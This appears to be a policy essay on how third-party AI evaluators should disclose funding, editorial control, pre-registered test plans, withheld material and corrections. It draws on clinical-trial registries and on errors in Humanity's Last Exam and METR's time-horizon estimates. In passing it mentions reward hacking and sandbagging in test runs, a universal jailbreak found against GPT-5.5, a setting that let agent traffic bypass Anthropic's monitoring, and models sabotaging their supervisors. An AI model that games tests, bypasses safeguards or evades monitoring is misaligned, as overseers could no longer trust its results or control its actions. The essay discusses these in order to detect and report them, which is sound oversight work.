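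Epoch AI gave Grok 4 a score of 2%, plus or minus 2 points, on the hardest FrontierMath problems, for solving one of 48. It also disclosed that network failures had interrupted eight attempts, which it scored anyway, generally as wrong. Readers can therefore work out that the score would have been 19% if Grok 4 had solved all eight. It would probably have solved none of them, given how it did on the others, but the published margin doesn't include this uncertainty, and outsiders would not have known about it without the disclosure.

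Evaluators run validity checks to find out whether a score means what it seems to mean. OpenAI wants reports to cover reward hacking, contamination, broken questions, sandbagging and refusals, and to explain how many results each problem affected and what the evaluator did about it. (In a refusal, the model's safeguards make it decline the task, which lowers the score without showing any lack of ability.) METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 is more useful with the figures from before and after human review, because readers can see how much the estimate depends on METR's judgement of what counts as cheating.

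An evaluator should report how much it checked as well as what it found. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its attempts. Reading 20 randomly chosen transcripts gives only an 18% chance of seeing a case, while reading 300 gives a 95% chance. Evaluators who read either number might write "we found no cheating", but that finding is much stronger evidence after 300 transcripts. The Canadian institute and the international network also want human reviewers to check a sample of the grades given by AI graders, and the report should state the size of that sample.

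### Who could change or block the report

A developer that can block reports can distort the public record even if every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators examine ten models and find serious problems in five, and developers block four of those five reports. The public sees six reports, only one of which describes serious problems. OpenAI's 2025 contract terms formally gave it the power to block reports. Readers can't tell from a report whether a developer had this power, so the evaluator should state who could read, change or block the report before publication, and whether anyone did.

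Many people in the field now want developers to give up this power. More than 100 people signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations that Transluce founded and chairs. The letter calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and to take no payment that depends on their findings. It would let developers redact text only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

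Evaluators still have good reasons to show a developer the draft. The developer's staff know how their systems work and can point out mistakes that an outsider would miss. Sharing a draft can also lead to better access. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI agreed to two extra visits so that METR and Redwood could resolve questions and address limitations in earlier versions of their report. This extended the work from two days to six.

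The mildest form of review gives the developer a fixed period, perhaps ten working days, to flag factual errors. The evaluator decides what to change and publishes when the period ends, whether or not the developer has replied. This causes some delay and gives the developer's press office time to prepare a rebuttal. A bigger problem is that the developer has little reason to flag errors in its own favour. The evaluator can limit the resulting bias by having another evaluator read the same draft, if the confidentiality terms allow it, and by listing the changes it made at the developer's request.

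A right to redact is more intrusive, and the harm it does depends on how narrowly the contract defines it. A right to redact "intellectual property", for example, could cover almost anything inside an AI company. Charnock and colleagues would let the developer remove sensitive information but have the evaluator state whether the missing text is material to the conclusions. Requiring that statement seems to me the most valuable condition.

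 Without it, a reader who meets a blacked-out paragraph can't tell whether it hid a server's name or the main evidence.

An exit clause lets the evaluator abandon the project if the developer breaks the terms or demands changes the evaluator can't accept. The clause must include the right to announce the departure, because silent exits distort the public record in the same way as blocked reports. An evaluator that uses this right loses weeks of work and probably its access to the next model, and the public learns only that something went wrong. Rumours may also hurt a developer that only argued about a deadline. The clause is most useful as a threat that makes the other terms easier to enforce.

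The terms should always cover corrections explicitly, because a developer may be slow to approve one when the mistake is in its favor. Giving the evaluator a standing right to publish corrections, subject to the same narrow check for sensitive details, would remove this problem.

### What an evaluator may keep back

The Canadian AI Safety Institute presumes openness but recognises three kinds of material that evaluators may have to withhold. Some test sets contain dangerous information, such as detailed questions and answers about making weapons. Records of successful attacks on a model's safeguards could serve as instructions for other attackers. Ordinary test questions may also have to be withheld to keep them out of training data.

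In each case the evaluator can publish something in place of the secret. For a dangerous test set, the Canadian institute suggests explaining how the authors built and validated it, and perhaps adding harmless made-up examples. For an attack, a general description may be enough. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a "universal jailbreak", a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests. OpenAI disclosed that the experts had built a custom harness to repeat a bypass pattern throughout the conversation, and that the jailbreak worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. Readers learn how serious the weakness was and roughly how much skill it took to exploit, without getting the pattern itself.

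For ordinary questions, an evaluator can publish a small sample. Epoch AI has released 12 of the 350 problems in the first version of FrontierMath, along with its prompt, its code and records of models' attempts at the public problems. Outsiders can use these to check how the evaluation is run, but they can't check the other 338 problems for mistakes. People still disagree about how much to hold back. The Canadian institute thinks a large share must be held back, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training.

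Evaluators can also share details with some parties without publishing them. The Canadian institute distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the developer, which may need full details of a weakness to fix it. An evaluator could let a government institute inspect its private questions, so that at least one outsider has checked them for faults.

Some findings should be withheld only until the developer has fixed the problem. During its three weeks at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting could route an AI agent's traffic around the company's monitoring. Publishing such a flaw before the company fixes it would help anyone trying to evade the monitoring. After the fix, there is little left to protect, and publishing could help other developers who may have the same flaw.

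When an evaluator withholds something, it should say so at the point in the report where the material would have appeared. A useful notice includes the type of material, the reason for withholding it, who made the decision, who has seen the full version, whether the conclusions depend on the material, and when the evaluator expects to release it. Sparing the developer or the evaluator embarrassment is not a valid reason, and it is hard to think of a safety reason for hiding who paid for the evaluation.

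### What reports leave out, and what the guidance asks for

Evaluators have described their tests much better than their own circumstances. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders, giving each 0, 1 or 2 points on several kinds of information. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for their access and resources and 0.15 for what the study calls integrity, which includes how the evaluators were chosen and paid. All seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes scored zero on integrity, so only developers' reports earned any points in that category.

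The scores measure only what was in each report. A zero doesn't mean an evaluator had a conflict of interest, and some may have disclosed their funding elsewhere. The sample is also old for this field. But in all seven cases, a reader with only the report could not have judged the evaluator's independence.

The main guidance documents differ in what they ask for.

| Guidance | Payment and conflicts | Model and settings | Uncertainty | Errors found after publication |
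|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Disclose possible conflicts | Version, prompts, temperature | Confidence intervals in almost all reports | Nothing |
| International Network | Nothing | Also host, reasoning effort and safeguards | Standard errors or intervals | Nothing, though version numbers record bug fixes |
| OpenAI | Nothing | Also harness, tools and budget | State when a score is a lower bound | Nothing |
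| Staufer and colleagues | How evaluators were selected and paid | Mostly left to guidance on each type of test | Assumptions and limitations | A contact and a route for corrections |

OpenAI says nothing about payment or editorial control, which is convenient for the company. But its technical advice on testing AI agents is the most detailed of the four. The international network's guide does not cover agent testing.

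The AI Evaluator Forum concentrates on independence. Its AEF-1 standard, which Transluce's *Governance* page dates to December 2025, comes with a checklist. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were early adopters. Evaluators who follow the standard confirm that the developer has no organisational or financial control over them. They also disclose conflicts of interest, such as shareholdings, and whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

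That last question is too narrow because it misses people who have just left a developer or are about to join one, as Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. According to Bak-Coleman, who links to METR's disclosures, one evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the answer on the checklist was "No". The journal *PNAS* asks its authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months, and the Forum could easily do the same and add a question about job offers. Barring everyone with such ties would be a mistake, because the field is small and many specialists have worked for developers.

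Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor's control. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but readers of Goodfire's findings about OpenAI should know about the investment. Disclosure doesn't resolve another of Bak-Coleman's objections, that wanting access to the next model can influence evaluators.

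There is no agreed list of disclosures to hold evaluators to yet, but a broader consensus may emerge from a Delphi study, in which experts answer several rounds of questions and can revise their views after seeing the group's earlier answers. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes a project, Evals-consensus, that is using this method to agree on evaluation practices. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a review of such practices published in June, was contributing to a Delphi study then in progress, probably the same one.

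Corrections are the biggest gap. The Canadian institute, the international network and OpenAI offer no advice on handling mistakes discovered after publication, and the Forum's open letter doesn't mention the subject. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who build AI safety benchmarks, finds a similar lack of norms for when to revise or retire a benchmark. Staufer and colleagues include corrections in their template, but only five of their 20 reports gave the public a way to give feedback and request corrections, and none stated the conditions under which its findings would go out of date. An evaluator could fix much of this with a few lines in every report stating where to report errors, where it will post changes, and after which events, such as a model update, readers should stop relying on the result.

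## Registering the test plan and recording later changes

Even if an evaluator discloses its harness, budget and number of attempts, it can mislead readers, because they can't tell whether it chose these settings before or after seeing the scores. Suppose an evaluator tests a model whose true success rate is 30%, using six equally good harnesses on 100 tasks each. The six scores will differ by chance, and the highest will average about 36%. If the evaluator publishes only the highest score, that score will be too high even if the evaluator describes the harness accurately.

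Registration reduces this problem because outsiders can compare the dated plan with the published report. Evaluators should adopt medicine's practice, but experience there suggests it achieves little when nobody makes the comparison.

### How a trial registry works

The US National Library of Medicine runs the largest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. It held information on more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, although US law doesn't require registration for most of them.

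The legal duties are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016). For every trial that the law covers, one responsible party, usually the sponsor, must enter the design, the treatments, the planned number of participants, the rules on who can take part and the expected dates. It must also enter each outcome it will measure. The primary outcome is the one that matters most, such as deaths within 30 days, and the others are secondary. The main deadlines, as of June 2026, were these:

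| Event | What the sponsor must do |
|---|---|
| The first participant enrols | Register within 21 days |
| Recruitment starts, pauses or stops | Update within 30 days, and give a reason if the trial stops early |
| An ethics board approves a change that participants must hear about | Update within 30 days |
| Most other changes to the plan | Update at least once every 12 months |
| The sponsor or the registry notices an error | Correct it within 15 days in the plan, or 25 days in the results |
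| The researchers finish collecting data on the primary outcome | Submit results within a year, or up to about two years later if the sponsor is seeking approval for the product |

Earlier versions of a registration stay public after an update, so a reader can see what the sponsor planned at any point. But the deadlines are loose. A sponsor can register up to three weeks after the trial has begun. It may also have a year to record a change to the primary outcome if participants needn't be told about the change, and a year is longer than many AI models stay current. The duty to correct errors ends once the sponsor has submitted all the required results and dealt with the registry's queries.

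Many leading journals are stricter and require registration before a trial starts, but plenty of researchers don't register in time. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials with completion dates from 2014 to 2017 and found that only 64% had been registered in advance.

### Positive results before and after registration

Heart research provides striking evidence for registration. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onward, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing the results,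 but none of the earlier ones.

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to pick the primary outcome afterwards, almost half of the 25 might have reported a success, not far below the rate in the earlier trials.

But registration may not have caused the fall, and Kaplan and Irvin state that their study cannot show causation. No trial before 2000 had registered and every later one had, so the comparison can't separate registration from anything else that changed around then. Kaplan and Irvin doubted that tougher comparisons were responsible, because 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones compared the treatment with a placebo. They found it harder to dismiss improvements in ordinary heart care, which leave a new treatment less room to help. The institute had also become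 much more involved in designing and running the trials.

The timing is another reason to doubt that the registry explains the disappointing results. 12 of the 25 later trials on their list received their first funding before 1997, the year of the law that created ClinicalTrials.gov. Many of these trials had probably enrolled patients before they could register, and their researchers may have fixed the primary outcome years earlier in a private plan.

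Registration probably deserves some of the credit, but that doesn't justify promising policymakers that it will reduce false alarms by a particular amount. The case for registration doesn't depend on the heart trials, because a dated plan lets outsiders detect a switched outcome if they check for one. Without a dated plan, they have almost no way to do so.

### Who compares the plan with the report

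*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) covered all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. It compared each report with the trial's original plan or, where no plan was public, its registry entry. The reports correctly presented 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without disclosing that these were new.

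Each extra outcome is another chance to find a benefit by luck. The trials had planned about 12 secondary outcomes each. At the usual standard of significance, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of seeming beneficial on any one outcome. With 12 unrelated outcomes, about one in four trials of such a drug will show at least one false benefit.

All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard that lets researchers change their outcomes if they declare and explain the changes. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials that fell short, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, while *The Lancet* published most of those it received, after an average delay of 150 days. Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* replied that planning in advance was important but "not an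 altar at which to worship". A plan can turn out to be a bad one, but CONSORT already allows for that. The *New England Journal of Medicine* argued that any interested reader could compare the documents, which the researchers had found took one to seven hours per trial.

Goldacre and colleagues applied the standard strictly. They counted a measurement at a different time as a different outcome, and they did not judge whether each discrepancy affected a trial's conclusions. Their figures therefore show how often reports departed from plans, but many of those departures may have been harmless. They also followed their own rule, disclosing two measures they added late in the project that were not in their plan.

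A reader who checks only the current registry entry can miss a change. For *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023) checked the full registry history of 1,746 randomised trials at German university medical centres. In 23% of the trials, the primary outcome in the registry changed after the trial began. In 36 trials, researchers made a major change, such as adding or dropping a primary outcome, after publishing the results.

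Holst and colleagues also compared the entries with the publications for a random sample of 292 trials. In 161 of them (55%), the primary outcome changed at some stage, and in 67 (23%) the change was major. Only 2 of the 161 publications mentioned the change. In 14% of the sample, the published outcome matched the latest entry but differed from an earlier version, so checking only the latest entry would have missed the change. These counts involve some judgement. Two reviewers comparing publications with their entries agreed only moderately before discussing their differences.

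*Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) found at least one discrepancy between the results in the registry and those in the published article for 74% of the late-stage trials it studied from high-impact journals.

All this supports the objection that amendments offer no protection if nobody reads them. An evaluator should therefore list the amendments next to the main result in its report, so that readers don't have to search for them. It should also ask a named person outside the team to compare the report with the original entry before publication. Even seven hours of checking is short compared with the evaluation, which typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

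### What to register for an AI test

METR's standard method already serves part of the purpose of registration. METR tries out harnesses on a small set of development tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set, for about 1,000 runs. Staff then look for reward hacking and check whether the model had enough tokens, and several people review the suspicious runs. METR uses the same kind of curve and the same two success rates, 50% and 80%, for every model, so people would notice if it invented a new measure for a model whose score it disliked.

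For each model, though, METR still has to choose a harness, decide which tasks need fixing and judge what counts as cheating. An evaluator with a standing method could register the method once, then file a one-page entry for each model before starting on the test set. This would also make registration feasible for a team with only a few days of access.

The entry should identify the exact version of the model, the question, one main outcome and any score that would change the conclusion. It should also settle some decisions that are easy to bend later:

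- when to stop improving the harness
- which faults justify removing a task
- what counts as cheating
- when to repeat an interrupted attempt.

A registry entry is useless if its main outcome is as vague as "hacking ability", because almost any score will fit. Each test plan should also have only one authoritative entry. Goldacre and colleagues found a clinical trial with three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a separate plan.

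Testers looking for unexpected failures can still register how long they will look, which systems they will examine and how many transcripts they will read, and then label what they find as exploratory. A single confirmed case of a model sabotaging its supervisors' work is important however the testers found it, but a claim about how often the model does this needs a planned sample.

### Where to file the plan when the model is secret

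An evaluator can file its test plan publicly if the model is already public. Holst and colleagues did this for their own study, posting the plan and a later amendment on the Open Science Framework, an online research repository. A public entry for an unreleased model could reveal that the model exists and help the developer prepare it for the test.

If the test plan can't be published because it contains confidential information about the model, the evaluator can file it with a trusted body. A private evaluator might use a government institute such as AISI, and an institute that runs its own tests could use a counterpart abroad. The developer shouldn't hold the only copy, because it has an interest in the result. The contract needs to allow the filing before work starts.

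An evaluator that can't yet show its plan to anyone can publish a hash of it, which is a short string that a standard program computes from a file. Changing one comma in the file produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the text. When the evaluator later releases the file, anyone can run the program and confirm that the hash matches. The evaluator should add random characters to the file before hashing it so that outsiders can't identify a short plan by hashing guesses. A dishonest evaluator could publish hashes of ten plans and later release only the one that suited its result. To prevent this, evaluators should number their hashes publicly and commit to releasing every plan.

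US law provides a precedent for delayed publication. The registry receives the entry for a trial of a new medical device on the usual schedule, but posts it only after the regulator has cleared the device for sale, unless the sponsor agrees to earlier posting. An entry for a device that is never cleared can therefore stay hidden indefinitely. A registry for AI tests would need a time limit, so that each entry became public when the developer released the model or after 12 months, whichever came first. If the model was still secret after 12 months, the evaluator could publish the entry without the sensitive details, so that the public would at least know a test had taken place.

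### Changing the plan after the first runs

An evaluator may discover only after seeing some runs that its plan has to change. The best test of a change is whether the evaluator would have made it if it had moved the score the other way. Readers can't observe that, so the evaluator needs evidence, such as a rule it wrote beforehand or a decision by someone who couldn't see the scores. Repairing a task that lacks a file usually passes this test, as does repeating runs after a network failure. Removing tasks because the model did badly on them fails it, as does changing the main outcome because another one gives a more striking number.

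In the following invented case, a developer gives an evaluator early access to a model called Q. The developer has promised extra safeguards if Q can solve 40% of a set of hacking tasks.

| Entry | What the evaluator had seen | What it recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan, January 4 | No scored runs | Q will make one attempt at each of 200 private tasks, with a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt. The main outcome is the share it solves. The evaluator chose the harness using 50 other tasks. Two reviewers who can't see the scores may remove any task that is impossible as written. |
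| Amendment 1, January 9 | Runs on 60 tasks | Error messages led the reviewers to check all 200 tasks. Six lack a necessary file, so the reviewers removed them, leaving 194. |
| Amendment 2, January 16 | All the scores | Q ran out of tokens in many of its failed attempts. The evaluator will repeat the whole test with a limit of 50 million. |

Under the original limit, Q solves 70 tasks, which is 35% of 200 or 36% of 194. With the higher limit, it solves 84 of the 194, or 43%, which is above the developer's threshold.

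Removing the six tasks is easy to defend. The reviewers followed a registered rule without seeing the scores, and the report can give both percentages to show how little the removal changed the result.

Raising the token limit is harder to judge, because the evaluator already knew that Q had fallen short. In a drug trial, a benefit that appeared only after such a change might well be a fluke. But Q did solve those 84 tasks, and an attacker could also pay for 50 million tokens, so the developer would be wrong to ignore the result. Still, the evaluator shouldn't present 43% as the result of the test it had planned. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 37% to 50%, so Q's true rate could still be below the threshold. The 43% also can't be compared with the scores of earlier models that had only 10 million tokens.

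The evaluator should therefore report 36% as the planned result, with 43% beside it as the result of a change made after the scores were known. If there is time, it should register a new test with 50 million tokens and fresh tasks. If its access runs out first, it should report that Q may have crossed the threshold, since wrongly reassuring readers could leave the model without necessary safeguards.

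### Results that never appear

A registry also shows which studies have started, so outsiders can notice when results don't arrive. Missing results are common in medicine. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) identified 4,209 trials whose results were due under US law by September 2019. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 41% of the trials and either on time or late for 64%, leaving 1,523 trials with no submitted results. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and the US government's own trials were the least likely to report on time, at 31%.

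More recent figures are somewhat better. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, reported that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the law had no results. The FDA (2026) selected its trials differently, so comparing the two figures doesn't measure progress precisely. Tidmarsh, in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, also describes an improvement after clearer rules took effect in 2017, though many trials still broke the rules. In Europe, only 48% of results appeared within the legal time limit (Pkhakadze, 2026, *Key Finding*). Enforcement has been light, though two companies received formal letters in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

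The missing results are probably not a random selection. The FDA believes that companies often withhold negative findings, which makes treatments look better in the public record than they are. Missing AI test results could make a system look either safer or more dangerous than it is, because a developer may want to withhold an alarming result, while an evaluator that wants attention may not bother to publish a dull one.

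METR's stated policy is to publish a time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. It says it applies this policy in every case. If it does, nobody can withhold a sound estimate for a public model because the result is embarrassing. Announcing the policy in advance would also make it harder for METR to justify an exception to a developer or a donor.

The rule still leaves a lot to METR's discretion. After an update in May 2026, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without time horizons. METR said it has limited capacity, skips some releases and can take a long time to finish a measurement, and it warned readers not to treat its results as a complete record. But it did not give a reason for each model, so a reader can't tell whether METR never tested GPT-5.5, was still working on it, or had an estimate it didn't trust.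 METR's changelog shows when it added each result but not when it began the test, so outsiders can't tell how long a result waited before it was added.

Requiring an estimate that METR can stand behind is sensible, but it can introduce bias if staff quickly accept the results they expected and spend extra weeks checking the surprising ones. Surprising results would then appear late or not at all. The evaluator can reduce this risk by registering the same checks for every model, including some that could raise a score and some that could lower it.

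The condition is also hardest to meet for the most capable models. On May 8, 2026, METR published an estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Publishing the estimate with a warning was better than withholding it. If METR had withheld every estimate in that range, policymakers would have had no METR estimates for the models that concern them most. The rule includes no commitments for models that developers use only internally.

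METR could close most of these gaps by listing each major public model as not started, in progress, published or abandoned, with the date testing began and the reason for stopping if it was abandoned. The trial registry already requires a reason when a study ends early. METR could also commit to publishing either an estimate or an explanation for its absence within perhaps 90 days of the model's release or the start of testing, whichever is later. Reporting an abandoned test might start rumours about the model, but readers already have to guess why estimates are missing.

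## Finding errors and judging whether they matter

An evaluator can follow its registered plan exactly and still publish a wrong number if the answer key is wrong or the analysis code has a mistake. Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used benchmark of expert-level questions, had many wrong answers in its key. METR's time horizon estimates had a statistical mistake. The results looked plausible in both cases, so readers could not have spotted the errors from the numbers alone.

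### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam by offering $500,000 in prizes for very hard questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the benchmark's web page, reports that people submitted more than 70,000 questions and that a question went to human reviewers only if several leading models failed it, which left about 13,000.

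This filter favoured questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answered one correctly was marked wrong and the question seemed hard. For example, if 5% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong keys and the models failed all of those, these 3,500 questions would make up 27% of the 13,000 that went to reviewers. The reviewers could easily have missed the errors. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully.

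After the release, the makers ran a bug bounty, paying people to report faults until March 21, 2025. Two weeks later they announced that they had removed every error participants had correctly flagged, along with questions that a web search could easily answer, and had finalized the set at 2,500 questions.

Later that year FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tested its agents on the chemistry and biology questions and noticed mistakes. It then checked the questions using human experts and AI analysis. For 29% of the text-only questions, plus or minus 3.7 points, it found peer-reviewed evidence that directly contradicted the official answer. The bounty had evidently missed many errors, so an evaluator shouldn't conclude that few remain just because people have stopped reporting them.

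FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted. The benchmark's makers also ran their own check. The revised *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) puts the error rate at 18% for a health-focused subset of questions, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count against a question. So a good part of the gap between 18% and 29% seems to come from how error is defined, specifically how many experts have to object.

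In August 2025 the best model on Scale AI's leaderboard scored about 25%, and errors in the answer key explained only some of its failures. These errors matter more as models improve. If 18% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 82%. A higher score would be suspicious because the model would have to reproduce some of the wrong answers, which it might do from memory since the questions are public.

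### What each kind of check needs

AI models have made it much easier to look for faults. Each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computer tasks for AI agents, had received an average of three hours of human review. An outside researcher then gave the instructions, files, reference solution and grading tests for every task to Claude Opus 4.5, which flagged 15 tasks as poorly tested. The researcher confirmed ten of these, rejected two as false alarms and lacked the expertise to judge the other three. In one confirmed case, the model under test was supposed to recover lost changes to a website, but it could read a folder containing copies of the finished files. Epoch AI has also used AI-assisted review on FrontierMath.

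An AI reviewer may share the misconception behind a wrong answer, so its failure to find an error is weak evidence that a question is sound. Sending private questions to a company's model could also expose them. METR will run its private tasks only with hosts that keep no data, and the same condition makes sense for an AI reviewer.

Every way of finding errors depends on what the evaluator has kept and published.

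| How an error surfaces | What to keep | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Internal re-analysis | Every attempt and grade, and the version of the code behind each published number | The intended formula, so that anyone can compare the code with it |
| Outside reports | A dated record of each report and the decision on it | A contact, the criteria for judging reports, and deadlines |
| Bounty | Money for rewards and a reserve of replacement questions | What counts as an error, and how many the bounty found |
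| Replication from released data | The exact data set behind the published result | Scores for each task, human completion times (including failed attempts) and the analysis code |
| Review by AI | Instructions, reference solutions, graders and transcripts in a form that a model can read | Which model did the review, how many items it flagged and how many of those people confirmed |

Evaluators can easily neglect to keep the old version of their code. Without that version, an evaluator that finds a mistake can't be sure which of its published numbers the mistake affected.

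### Where outsiders can report an error

Staufer and colleagues found that most evaluation reports give outsiders nowhere to send a complaint. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy as part of a standard format for reporting evaluations. Each report would link to a submission form and name the team responsible for answering. The organisation would publish its criteria for reviewing complaints and its deadlines for responding and reaching a decision. Confirmed findings would lead to a correction or further testing. The proposal is written for developers, but third-party evaluators could adopt it almost unchanged.

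Error reports should go to a named team, because when they go to a general inbox, everyone can assume that a colleague is dealing with the problem. The person who decides whether an error matters should not have produced the result, though an organisation of ten people may have to borrow someone from another evaluator. Deadlines could be short, perhaps three working days to acknowledge a report and twenty to decide, with a public explanation if the decision takes longer.

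A public form will attract many bad reports, especially now that anyone can have an AI model write one. Dhar and colleagues suggest using an established template for reports of flaws. A useful form would ask which result is wrong, what the correct value should be and how to reproduce the problem. These questions discourage vague complaints without turning away an expert who has found one bad answer.

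The evaluator also has to decide whether people may talk about the errors they find. For the bounty on Humanity's Last Exam, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety accepted reports only through a private form and disqualified anyone who posted questions or errors publicly. The main set of questions was already public, so this rule was harder to justify than it would be for a secret test set. It also made it harder for outsiders to see which errors people had reported and whether the makers had dealt with them. A better compromise would be to have reporters stay quiet for a limited time, say 30 days, and then let them publish the error without repeating the question.

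### METR's flattened curves

METR's mistake was in the step where it turns a model's successes and failures into a time horizon. It was harder to see than a wrong answer key, because the published number would be wrong even if every task and grade were right.

METR models the probability *p* that a model succeeds at a task as follows:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* is the slope, which sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 50% for any slope. With a slope of 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a task a quarter as long as its horizon.

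METR has to estimate *h* and *β*, which it does by maximum likelihood. It runs the model several times on each of about 230 tasks, then uses a program to search for the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Each task counts for less if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks.

Until March 3, 2026, the program's code subtracted *β*² from the quantity it was meant to maximise, as METR explained in a note later that month. Statisticians often add a penalty like this, called regularization, to stop a program from fitting extreme curves to thin data, but METR had no good reason to push its slopes towards zero. Steeper curves have a larger *β* and so incurred a larger penalty, which led the program to fit curves that were flatter than the data warranted.

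Flatter curves raised the estimates for the strongest models because METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours and few that come close. Most of the evidence about a strong model comes from tasks shorter than its horizon, where it usually succeeds. The program has to extend the curve from there to the point where success drops to 50%, which a flatter curve reaches later. Suppose a model solves 80% of tasks that take a person 72 minutes. With a slope of 0.6, the curve reaches 50% at about 12 hours. With a slope of 0.55, it gets there at about 15 hours, so an 8% change in the slope raises the horizon by almost a quarter. This example holds the 80% horizon fixed, but in METR's real fits the penalty also tended to lower it.

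For weak models, the effect on the 50% horizon tended to go the other way. Most of the tasks are longer than a weak model's horizon, so flattening the curve lowers the estimate.

METR fixed this by making the penalty 10,000 times weaker relative to the data, which left it with no practical effect. Estimates of the 50% horizon fell by up to 20% for recent models and changed less for earlier ones. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in a footnote to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had estimated the model's horizon at about 14.5 hours on February 20. The fix lowered the estimate by 17% to about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

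METR corrected the Opus 4.6 estimate quickly, 11 days after publishing it, but gave few details in its public record of the change. The dated update log on its time-horizon page has 17 entries from March 2025 to May 2026. Nearly all are about new models or measurements, and only the March 3 entry is about a mistake. In one line, METR wrote that it had corrected a regularization mistake that affected its measurements, but it didn't state which estimates had changed, by how much or in which direction. Someone who had quoted 14.5 hours could have read the entry without learning that the number was now 12. Adding "Opus 4.6 falls from 14.5 hours to 12" would have solved this.

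### Looking for the next mistake

After finding one clear mistake, METR looked for others. The March 20 note reports about a dozen alternative analyses of the same data, mostly using Opus 4.6 as the example because it was then the top model and so the most sensitive to assumptions.

In one check, METR found that its standard curve can give a lower score to a model that does strictly better. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very short tasks, for which the formula predicts near-certain success. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on short tasks had flattened the fitted curve, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

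METR also removed the roughly 15% of tasks that are publicly available. Most models' 50% horizons moved by 5% to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing a handful of public AI research tasks on which it had done extremely well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can move a result.

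The human times are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's "true" length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses, used when there is no human time, fall within a factor of about four. Allowing for this noise might lower the best models' horizons by around 30%, but METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

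Most of these variations reduced the 50% time horizons of recent models, but the new estimates stayed within the published intervals. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of these variations. It has continued to publish such checks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes a section on robustness and an appendix on diagnosing the time-horizon estimates.

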